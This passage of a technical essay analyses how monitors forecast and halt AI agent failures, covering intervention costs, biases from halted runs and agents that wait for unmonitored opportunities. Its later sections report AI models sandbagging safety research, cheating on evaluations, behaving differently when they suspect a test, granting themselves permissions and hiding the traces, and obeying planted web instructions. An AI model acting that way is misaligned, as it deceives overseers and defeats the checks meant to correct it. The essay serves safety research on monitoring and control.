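They report 7.3 disrupted runs for every rescued run with MiniMax-M2.1, and 1.5 with GLM-4.7. For MiniMax-M2.1, a fall of 26 points at that ratio means that about 30 runs in 100 went from success to failure and 4 went the other way. So r is about 11% and d about 47%, and the intervention would help only if more than 80% of runs failed without it. The actual figure was 36%. (The paper also has a table of pooled counts with 62 disrupted and 61 rescued runs for this model. Those counts don't fit such a large fall, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

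All the observed disruptions came from interventions in runs where the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. An agent based on Qwen-3-8B, asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, had the correct answer immediately. The critic intervened, the agent began searching, and after two more interventions it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

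None of the six thresholds tested raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate above the 57% it achieved without the critic; the best gave 54%. At the original threshold, success was 51%, compared with 49% when the same number of interventions came at arbitrary times. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Choosing the better of two finished runs could have added 7 to 11 points, but this method can't prevent damage during a run, such as the deletion of a database.

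The intervention did help on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, which was above the break-even rate of 82% calculated from the estimates of r (12%) and d (56%). In the full test, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot with so few successes gives only a rough estimate of d, but a pilot would have been enough to rule out the critic for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA.

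### RESCUE: the cost of a false alarm

*RESCUE* tests alarms by restarting simulated robots from the same saved states with different responses. Its 128,340 continuations came from 1,562 runs of two robot-control models. The scripted recovery routine described earlier did not always help. In one set of runs, where random movement errors weakened the robot, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

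The study also calculates the cost of responding to an alarm by stopping the robot and starting again. A reset costs 1 unit, and a typical successful run costs 0.1 units of time. Suppose a share p of runs fail, and stopping a failing run early saves an average of s units per failure, with missed failures counting as zero. If a false alarm costs c units, including the replacement attempt, stopping is worthwhile only if the share of successful runs with a false alarm is below

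f* = [p/(1 − p)] × s/c.

In the main tests, 11% to 14% of runs failed. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would have to limit false alarms to 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. At that limit, about five in six alarms would be correct.

The actual monitors did worse. One raised an alarm when the robot's arm had stopped making progress. Its threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate for one of the robot-control models was 7.25%, and the monitor was worth using only if the rate stayed below 1.01%. Using it added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task. *RESCUE* also evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set with five standard measures of detection and timing. The results were in the monitor's favour in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations reliably saved anything over never stopping in that comparison.

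These results depend on how little is lost when an attempt fails. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so stopping early could save at most the time for one attempt, about 0.2 resets. For an agent that might delete a database, H would be far larger and the operator could tolerate many more false alarms. Responding to an alarm with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the extra loss by a factor of between 3 and 13, but it still showed no clear benefit over doing nothing in the main tests.

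### When equal risks need different responses

The decision rule treats r as known, but two states with the same q can have very different values of r. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored saved states in ALFWorld and tried three actions from each: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. No threshold on the risk score could separate the two groups, because they were mixed across the whole range.

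Calibration doesn't help with this, because it changes the numbers without changing the order of the states. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated a confidence score, its average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve. When they kept the same inputs and type of model but trained the model to predict the value of handing over instead of failure, the average loss compared with the best action in each state fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, before costs.

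In a test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of all three actions handed 35% of tasks to GPT-5.4, and 45% succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

An operator could collect similar data on a dangerous agent by restarting it in a sandbox from each saved state, both with and without the planned intervention. In ALFWorld, running both took about twice as much computation as letting the agent continue without intervention.

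## Keeping estimates valid when alarms trigger intervention

When a monitor halts an agent, nobody sees how that run would have ended. The more often the monitor intervenes, the less information its logs contain about how the agent behaves without intervention, and an estimate of q from those logs can make a dangerous state look safe. Predictions that change the outcomes they predict are called performative. The problem has received most attention in medicine, where a good warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

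### The agent alone and the agent with its monitor

Write q for the committor of the agent left alone, and qₘ for that of the agent with its monitor, counting a halted run as a safe return. Suppose that in the four-state example the monitor halts the agent on 90% of its visits to C, where it holds a credential that nobody gave it. The agent can then go on to delete data only after the other 10%, so

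qₘ(C) = 0.10 × (0.20 + 0.20 qₘ(W)).

The monitor does nothing in W, where the agent is working around a blocked step, so qₘ(W) is still one eighteenth of qₘ(C).

| | Agent alone | Agent with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Committor in C | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Committor in W | 1 in 89 | 1 in 899 |
| Average steps between failures | 9,006 | 90,951 |

The right-hand column assumes that someone removes the credential before the agent resumes work, because otherwise a halt is not a safe return.

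An operator needs qₘ to forecast how many failures will happen in production, but needs q to decide whether to halt the agent, because the choice is between halting it and leaving it alone. An operator with a threshold of 10% who used the 2.0% figure would stop halting the agent in C, and the risk there would go back to 20%. Leaving the agent alone can still mean keeping some safeguards on. If the operator is considering another alarm in W, the alternative is an agent that the monitor will probably catch in C, so the relevant risk in W is 1 in 899.

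Whether a safety claim should rest on q or qₘ depends on its wording. "This system rarely deletes data" is a claim about qₘ, and it holds only while the monitor works as well as it did in testing. A claim that the agent would be safe without the monitor, or that a new version is safer than the old one, should rest on q. If an update doubled the agent's risk in C from 20% to 40%, the monitored figure would rise only from 2% to 4%, which is easy to miss in a small log.

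Pirracchio and Xia (2023) argue in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that causal reasoning should guide this choice. In simulations, they compared six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three performance measures with one of two data sources, and found that some worked better than others.

### What halted runs do to an estimate

If we have only logs of the monitored agent, our estimate of q(C) depends on how we treat the halted visits and how the monitor chose them. In the earlier example with two hidden kinds of excursion, half of the agents in C have a mistaken note in their plans and a 38% risk of deleting data, while the others have a 2% risk. The last two rows of the table describe a monitor that halts 90% of the visits with the note and none of the others.

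| Which visits to C the monitor halts | How the analyst treats them | Estimate of q(C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% |
| 90%, at random | As safe returns | 2.0% |
| 90%, at random | As failures | 92% |
| 90%, at random | Drops them | 20.2% |
| 90% of those with the note | As safe returns | 2.9% |
| 90% of those with the note | Drops them | 5.3% |

Dropping the halted visits works if the monitor picks them at random, because the remaining visits are then typical, but it biases the estimate if the monitor picks the dangerous ones. In the last row, only one in eleven of the remaining visits has the note, compared with half of all visits. A better monitor makes this bias worse because it leaves fewer dangerous runs to observe.

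Even with random halting, the estimates depend on how much of each run we drop. If we discard every excursion that ends in a halt, the estimate for C is still correct, but the estimate for W falls from 1.1% to 0.12%. This happens because the monitor only halts excursions that have reached C, which are much more dangerous than the average excursion from W. If we instead keep every step up to the halt and leave out only the halt itself, we can still estimate from the log how often the agent goes from W to C.

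Without any assumption about how the monitor selects runs to halt, the log only bounds q(C). The value is lowest if every halted run would have returned to safety and highest if every one would have failed. In the example with random halting, the bounds are 2% and 92%.

### Retraining on monitored runs

These biases can feed back into the monitor. Suppose its alarm goes off when the predicted risk reaches 10%, 90% of alarms lead to a halt, and the operator regularly retrains the score on the latest logs, counting halts as safe returns.

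| Stage | Score in C | Share of visits halted | Steps between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor | – | 0 | 9,006 |
| First score | 20% | 90% | 90,951 |
| After one retraining | 2% | 0 | 9,006 |
| After two retrainings | 20% | 90% | 90,951 |

Because the alarm prevented deletions, the data for the first retraining contain few of them, and the retrained model stops raising the alarm. Deletions then return to their old rate, the next retraining includes them and restores the alarm, and the cycle repeats.

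Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove a similar result for responses that are gradual instead of all-or-nothing. They assume that each new score fits its data perfectly, that nothing else changes between rounds, and that a higher score leads to a larger intervention. The scores then either settle at a fixed value or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly the intervention responds to the score.

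For the agent, suppose the monitor halts a share of visits equal to 4.45 times the score, so that a score of 20.2% again leads it to halt 90% of visits. Successive scores are then 20%, 2%, 18%, 4% and 17%, and they slowly settle at about 11%. If the multiple were 5 or more, they would never settle. At 11%, the monitor halts only 47% of visits, and the agent fails about half as often as it would with no monitor. If the operator had kept the first score, the agent would have failed about a tenth as often as with no monitor.

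*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes the same distinction in general terms. A "performatively stable" model doesn't change when it is retrained on the data its own use produces. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest prediction error on the data its own use produces. A stable model can be far from optimal, and neither property guarantees that the model prevents the most harm, because an alarm that prevents a deletion makes its own prediction look wrong.

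Better training methods don't remove the problem. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which the fitting procedure improves from one round to the next but observed accuracy gets worse, so an organisation might reject a better update. They also consider keeping the old score in use and adding the new one on top, so that the new score correctly describes the risk that remains after the old one has had its effect. They prove that in a simple case this brings everyone towards the same level of risk, but in another example the scores vary chaotically.

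*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates three rounds of the loop. Without any alarm, about half the cases end badly. With an alarm and an intervention that always works, about 1 in 33 do. After retraining on the second round's data, the new model underestimates the risk, and bad outcomes rise again. Boeken and colleagues could predict this rise before deploying the new model by checking which cases it would flag and how intervening had affected such cases in the recorded data. An operator can do the same by running a retrained monitor on old runs and counting the alarms that disappear.

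### Evidence from medicine

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because hospitals had given them intensive care, and they would probably have done worse at home than the model predicted. In the same way, a model trained on monitored agents may learn that unauthorised credentials are harmless.

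Adding the intervention as another input to the model doesn't help much. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a heart-disease model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one example patient, it gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. This is probably because people who take the medication were already at higher risk, not because it harms them. If a monitor sends warnings to agents in trouble, a model could similarly make warnings appear to cause failures.

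When an alarm prompts an intervention that prevents the failure, the alarm looks inaccurate. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a hospital model whose accuracy stayed constant while doctors acted on more of its alerts. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed share of bad outcomes that the model had flagged was about 40% too low, and the observed share of alerts followed by a bad outcome was about 65% too low. Among patients without an alert, the share who stayed well was unaffected, because the simulated model influenced treatment only through alerts.

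The same thing happens with the earlier agent that has two routes to deletion. If nobody acts on it, an alarm in C flags the two thirds of failures that involve the credential. Once the monitor halts 90% of visits to C, most of those failures no longer happen, and the alarm flags only about 17% of the failures that still occur. An operator might replace the alarm for poor performance, even though it is preventing most of the deletions.

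Intervention can also make a predictor look better by causing the failures it predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients denied treatment are those who would benefit more from it. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUROC rises. The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients, and in its numerical experiments the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. An operator could cause similar harm by giving a smaller budget to agents with a high predicted risk of task failure. More of them would then fail, and the predictor would look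 better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, then its use either changed no treatment or did so only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. For the four-state agent, a score of 20% in C *should* therefore stop matching the observed failure frequency once halting begins. A mismatch doesn't prove that the monitor works, though, since the agent may have become safer for some other reason.

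Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) prove in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that monitoring only untreated patients is valid under either of two conditions, along with some independence assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded information, treatment does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Random halting in C meets this condition, but halting based on an unrecorded note does not. The second is that the difference between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time. Changes in the estimate are then correct even though the estimate itself is wrong. For example, if an update raised the risk by 5 percentage points for agents with and without the note, the 5.3% estimate would also rise by about 5 points.

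The second condition fails if the change affects mainly the runs that the monitor halts. Suppose an update adds 10 points to the risk of agents with the note and leaves the others alone. The true average rises by 5 points, but the estimate from unhalted visits rises by only 0.9. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50%. This heavy reliance on the model substantially delayed detection of a change in risk concentrated among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

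They also tested their method on a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia, using the records of 2,434 surgical patients. The method raised an alarm in late 2020 about a change that seems to have begun that May, during the pandemic. The test shows that the method can detect change, but it doesn't show whether the method copes with feedback, because the model had not guided these patients' treatment. Evidence from models in live use is scarce. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of how medical models perform over time have used research datasets or registries.

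Monitors can also interfere with each other. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a simulation based on intensive-care data found that using a predictive model may impair other models as well as that one. If one monitor halts agents that pick up credentials, the logs used to train a second monitor will contain few cases where picking up credentials led to harm.

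### Recovering the missing outcomes

The first step is to log each intervention as a separate outcome. Counted this way, the monitored agent starting from C is halted before reaching either set in 90.1% of cases, returns to normal work in 7.9% and deletes data in 2.0%. The log should also record the score, the monitor's version, the reason for the halt, and what the operator did next. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that hospitals keep a similar record of everyone affected by a model's predictions. Logging interventions takes little effort and prevents halts from being counted as safe returns, but it can't show what would have happened without them.

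Boeken and colleagues prove that the features and outcomes of monitored cases are not enough to recover what the risk would have been without the alarm. That risk can be recovered if the records also include the action taken and everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and if some comparable cases received no action. In their simulation, every high-risk case received the intervention, so the correction had to extrapolate from a curve fitted to low-risk cases. A correction would also have to extrapolate for an agent whose monitor halted every visit to C.

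Ansari and colleagues instead correct the observed figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented. In their simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true values, but the method requires a good estimate of how well the intervention works. It also covers only one prediction per patient, whereas a monitor may score an agent at every step.

At first, an operator can run the monitor silently, recording its scores without acting on them, so that intervention doesn't hide any outcomes. This measures q directly and shows how many alarms to expect. However, every failure the monitor could have prevented still happens, so the silent period has to take place in a sandbox when failures would be serious. The results also go out of date when the agent or its tasks change.

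**Leaving some alarms unanswered.** To keep the estimate current, a program can ignore a random 10% of alarms and count each of those runs ten times. Runs without an alarm count once, and halted runs are not counted. Suppose 18,000 excursions start from W and 1,000 of them reach C. The monitor halts about 900, and about 20 of the other 100 delete data. Counting each of these 20 ten times gives about 200 deletions, or 1.1% of the 18,000 excursions, which is the correct q(W).

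Weighting also works when the monitor targets the more dangerous runs. In the example with the note, the monitor lets through 10% of the visits with the note and all of the others. If we count each remaining visit with the note ten times and each of the others once, we get back to 20.2%, instead of the 5.3% we got by dropping the halted visits. But we need to know the probability of letting each run continue, so a program has to make the random choice. People's responses to alarms change with experience, and Feng and colleagues cite evidence of this among doctors using a sepsis alert.

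The program should draw once per excursion, not at every step. If it drew at every step, an agent that stayed above the threshold for five steps would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of continuing throughout. A run that did continue would count 100,000 times and dominate the estimate.

Measuring q(C) with a relative error of 10% again takes about 390 runs from C. At a 10% share, this requires 3,900 alarms, and about 80 of the runs end in deletion. That is acceptable in a test environment with disposable data, but not on a live database. In medicine, which has no such test environment, Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, but those patients lose any benefit from it. Ansari and colleagues add that this becomes harder to justify once the tool is part of standard care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise which caregivers have access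 to the model, which measures whether it improves outcomes, not just whether its predictions are accurate.

Unlike doctors, agent developers can save the complete state when the alarm goes off, halt the real agent, and let a copy continue in isolation with the monitor switched off. The copy's outcome then replaces the one that was lost by halting the agent. Out of 1,000 visits to C, the monitor would halt 900, and about 182 of the copies would go on to delete disposable data. Adding the roughly 20 real deletions from the other 100 visits gives the correct deletion rate of 20.2%.

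The copy includes the agent's whole context, so the method works even if the monitor chose runs based on an unlogged note. The method also puts no real data at risk. As with other restarts, the snapshot must be taken before the agent receives any warning.

The main weakness, as with all sandbox restarts, is that the copy may behave differently in a simulated environment, and an agent that notices the isolation might act more carefully than it would in the real system. Copying the agent also doesn't remove the monitor's earlier influence. If an agent keeps notes between tasks and has learned that picking up credentials gets it halted, it may avoid them or hide them better, and each copy inherits those notes. To find out what the agent would do if it had never had a monitor, the operator has to start with a clean memory and run the monitor silently from the beginning.

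## Failures that come suddenly or are timed on purpose

An alarm can only warn of a failure if something recognisable happens first. In the original four-state agent, something always does: every deletion begins with a blocked step (W) and an unauthorised credential (C). A real agent may also go straight from normal work to failure. The share of failures that leave enough time for a warning sets a ceiling on what any alarm can achieve. If the alarm threshold is a and the response takes L steps, the ceiling on early warning is

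Pr( q ≥ a at some step at least L steps before the failure, given that the agent fails ).

Here q is the true committor given the complete state, so a better monitor can approach the ceiling but not raise it.

Suppose that the agent in S, its normal work, now also has a 0.0001 chance per step of deleting data directly. Its chance of staying in S falls from 0.99 to 0.9899. At each step in S it starts an excursion that will end in deletion with probability 0.01 × 1/89, or about 0.000112. The share of deletions that come without warning is therefore

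0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01/89) = 0.89/1.89 ≈ 47%.

The jump doesn't change q(W) or q(C), because their equations don't use the transitions out of S. A monitor that knew q exactly would pass every calibration test on intermediate states and still miss nearly half of the deletions. The ceiling is 53% at best, and lower if the operator needs more time:

| Threshold | State that sets off the alarm | Ceiling, 1 step needed | 2 steps needed | 3 steps needed |
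|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | C | 53% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | W | 53% | 53% | 5.8% |

Without the jump, a monitor that halts the agent on 90% of its visits to C lengthens the average time between failures from 9,006 steps to 90,951. With the jump, the same monitor lengthens it only from 4,766 steps to about 9,100.

The failure rate can still include these jumps, because its formula covers every move out of the safe set, including moves straight into F. But calculating it requires an estimate of the jump's probability. About 30,000 steps of normal work without a jump are needed to show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 0.0001.

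### Four causes

A failure can look sudden for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Better features | Shorter time steps | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truly random jump | No help | Help only to block the action itself | No help |
| An outside event, such as a hostile input | Help if the event gives notice | Help to check the input before the agent reads it | Help only after the agent has read it |
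| A build-up that the chosen state doesn't record | Help | Sometimes help | Help if the agent has seen the cause |
| An agent that waits for an opportunity | Help to recognise the opportunity | Help only to block the action itself | Disputed |

### Random jumps

A language model draws its words at random, so an agent may occasionally choose a disastrous command in a state where it nearly always chooses a harmless one. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 given the complete state, no extra feature can improve the forecast, because the outcome depends on a draw that hasn't happened yet. Dividing each step into ten parts only spreads the same risk over the parts, at about 1 in 100,000 each.

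It is still useful to divide a step at one point, after the agent writes a command and before any software runs it. At that point q is close to 1, and there is too little time for a person to intervene but enough for a program that blocks certain commands.

Climate researchers face the same limit when they forecast further ahead than they can predict individual events. In the El Niño model described earlier, q changes smoothly in some regions and too sharply to measure in others. In *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin*, Lucente, Herbert and Bouchet (2021) call the first kind of region "probabilistically predictable" and the second "probabilistically unpredictable". A random jump from normal work is probabilistically predictable because an operator can know the odds and plan for them, but can't tell which run will fail.

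Reducing the randomness may not help as much as expected. For weak noise of strength σ, theory generally predicts that the average wait for a transition grows like exp(ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the height of the barrier between two states. Halving σ would multiply the exponent by four. In simulations of the El Niño model, Lucente and colleagues found that the waiting times did not follow this law over a very large range of weak noise. They suggest this is because the model's two long-run patterns intertwine in an intricate way. An operator who measures an agent's failures at a high sampling temperature should therefore be careful about extrapolating to a low one.

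The committor can still help measure how exposed a system is to random transitions. In *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026) studied a model of algae that suddenly bloom under Arctic ice. They calculated the width of the zone around q = ½ where the outcome is uncertain. In weak noise, the logarithm of the average time to a bloom increases linearly with the inverse square of this width. The width remains well defined even when blooms come too fast for the usual warning statistics. However, it indicates the general level of risk, not when the next bloom will come. Calculating it also requires the model's equations, and nobody has such equations for an agent.

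### Outside events

An agent may work normally until it opens a web page that contains malicious instructions. Its state beforehand contains no sign of them. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a similar problem in climate systems that tip because outside conditions change quickly. Forecasting this tipping may require the expected future conditions as well as the system's present state and the rules by which it evolves.

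For an agent, it helps to separate the chance that a hostile input arrives from the chance that the agent obeys it. Developers can test how likely the agent is to obey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every test of instructions planted in its inputs. The chance that a hostile input arrives depends on attackers, and the agent's old logs may not predict it well. Suppose the 0.0001 jump in the example comes entirely from hostile pages that the agent obeys at once. If attackers plant ten times as many of these pages, the share of deletions that come without warning rises from 47% to 90%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

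A program can provide some warning by holding each new input and checking it before the agent reads it. Activations can help only once the agent has read the input, when very little time may be left. Gao's test of probes for planted instructions showed that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that the alarm catches any of these cases.

### Build-up that the state leaves out

Some failures look sudden only because nobody recorded the right variable. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested agents that kept a written record of their surroundings and updated it after every step. The tasks, such as moving objects between rooms and containers, were simulated, so the exact state was always known. Success rates fell abruptly as the tasks grew. On the object-moving task, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at the smallest size and never at four times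 that size.

Song and Cai then compared, in failed runs near this collapse, when the agent first took an invalid action and when its record became unreliable. They counted the record as unreliable once its agreement with the truth, averaged over several steps, fell below one half. Across three kinds of task and two models, the record became unreliable first in 71% to 78% of runs, with a median lead of two steps. In nearly all the others, both happened in the same step. A monitor that checked only whether actions were valid would have given no warning.

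The study used small, older models and counted invalid actions rather than harmful ones. The comparison covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often an agent with a bad record recovers, which we would need to calculate q. Outside a simulation nobody has the complete true state, but a program could compare an agent's notes with its actual files and accounts every few steps.

Sometimes a build-up leaves a trace even when its cause is unknown. When a system slowly loses stability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Du Plessis and colleagues explain the most common way to measure this. If a disturbance shrinks at rate α, the correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart is

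φ = exp(−αΔ).

As the system approaches its tipping point, α falls towards 0 and φ rises towards 1. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the recovery time 1/α grows from 1.4 to 9.5 measurement intervals.

This warning works only if stability declines slowly and steadily, the noise is weak and simple, and there are enough frequent measurements. If any of these conditions fails, the method can miss a real change or report one that isn't happening. Strong noise can also push a system into a new state while its stability stays the same, in which case φ need not change beforehand.

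An operator could look for the same sign by tracking how long an agent takes to return to normal work after a blocked step. If recoveries get slower over several weeks, something about the agent or its tasks has probably changed. Slower recoveries don't by themselves mean a higher q, so they are only a reason to investigate. If an agent switches between unrelated tasks, the trend may not be steady enough to measure.

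Better features may not help if q changes as sharply as in the unpredictable regions of the El Niño model, because two states that look the same to any practical monitor can then have very different chances of failure. An operator can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of temporary files, and running continuations from each version. If the failure rates differ greatly, the monitor has little chance of estimating q there.

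### An agent that waits for an opportunity

The hardest case is an agent that would cause serious harm but does so only when it expects to succeed. The argument that committors would fail here has four steps:

1. The agent behaves normally unless it has an opportunity, meaning enough access to do what it wants and little chance that someone will stop it.
2. Test runs don't include real opportunities, because testers can't risk the harm.
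3. The test data therefore contain no failures of this kind, and a model trained on them learns a q near zero for every state it sees.
4. When an opportunity arises in production, the agent acts, and the learned q is most wrong in the state where it matters most.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 excursions meets an opportunity, and the agent takes it half the time. The true q is then 50% at the opportunity but only 0.05% before it. A model trained on tests estimates q as zero in both places. Better data could correct this estimation error, but the true q would still be too low to set off an alarm until the opportunity arrived.

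Testers can try to solve the first problem by simulating opportunities, but this works less well if the agent recognises the simulation. Suppose the agent takes an opportunity with probability g, recognises a test with probability r, and never takes the opportunity in a test it recognises. The failure rate in tests is then (1 − r)g. With g = 50% and r = 95%, that is 2.5%, one-twentieth of the true rate, and 100 tests would have an 8% chance of producing no failures at all. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

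In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the result does not show that such behaviour would arise by accident.

The first step of the argument is the weakest for current models, because harmful or unhelpful behaviour that depends on the situation often has a simpler explanation. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements of a coding task described as safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of task was described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's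 monitors did not flag it. But thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. One of OpenAI's researchers suggests that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. In that case the cause is a condition that the monitor doesn't record, and adding the task's description to the state would help.

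### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, and this can change their behavior in either direction. Two results from a 2025 joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research fit the strategic argument. Researchers edited the models' written reasoning, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that removing the suspicion of a test led to more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules, while adding it led to fewer.

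peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

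If those two rates applied generally, tests could understate how often agents cheat in production. Suppose an agent cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 10% of production runs. It would then cheat in about 12% of test runs and 31% of production runs.

A larger comparison found the opposite effect. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test than in the coding work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of production runs.

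The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. The test cases matched the production cases only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were wrong.

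The size and direction of the error therefore have to be measured for each agent and each test, and published data rarely include these measurements. Anthropic used tools that read a model's activations to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a definite choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Even the 43% may be too low, since Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

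One way to reduce the problem is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that when models continued real conversations, their written reasoning mentioned tests about as often as in production, which was not the case in traditional tests. For agents, a second language model must invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can still reveal the simulation.

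The other remedy is to search for the missing opportunities directly. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to modify tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. The states they find are good starting points for continuations because they supply failures that ordinary tests lack. Because the search is deliberate, it doesn't show how often an agent would reach such a state by itself.

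### Can activations show intent in time?

The main reply to the strategic argument is that an agent that intends harm has to represent this intention somewhere before it acts, so a probe might detect it while the agent's behaviour still looks normal. Some evidence supports this. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could tell when the models with planted triggers were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They cautioned that planted behaviour might be much easier to detect than a motive that developed in ordinary training.

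Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a more natural example from tests of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The model inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Meanwhile, its activations showed patterns that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation. Anthropic says such behaviour was extremely rare and probably came from trying to complete the user's task, not from a hidden goal. The example shows that activations can reveal something that visible behaviour hides, but not that they do so early enough to prevent anything, because the published account gives no lead time.

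Written reasoning is an even less reliable source of warning. The British AI Security Institute tested five leading models in 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated. Considering whether an action was cheating did not stop models from taking it. A later report from the institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. This makes activations more important as evidence, though they may not be sufficient.

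Intent may also not appear early. An agent may have a stable tendency to exploit certain opportunities without thinking about them until one arises. The tendency would then be in the model's weights, and its activations might show nothing unusual until the last step. Alternatively, the agent might be looking for an opportunity in every run. A probe could then detect this at any time, which would be a good reason not to use the agent, but the reading would be equally high in runs where no opportunity came. The probe would not predict when the agent was about to act in either case. The near-chance results of early probes within tasks also call for caution, although those probes were meant to detect ordinary task failures rather than intent.

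### Estimating the ceiling from past failures

An operator who saves the agent's complete state at regular intervals can estimate the ceiling as follows:

1. Collect every known failure, whether or not an alarm went off.
2. For each one, restore states from at least L steps before the failure and run continuations to measure q.
3. Count the share of failures in which q was at or above the threshold in at least one of these states.

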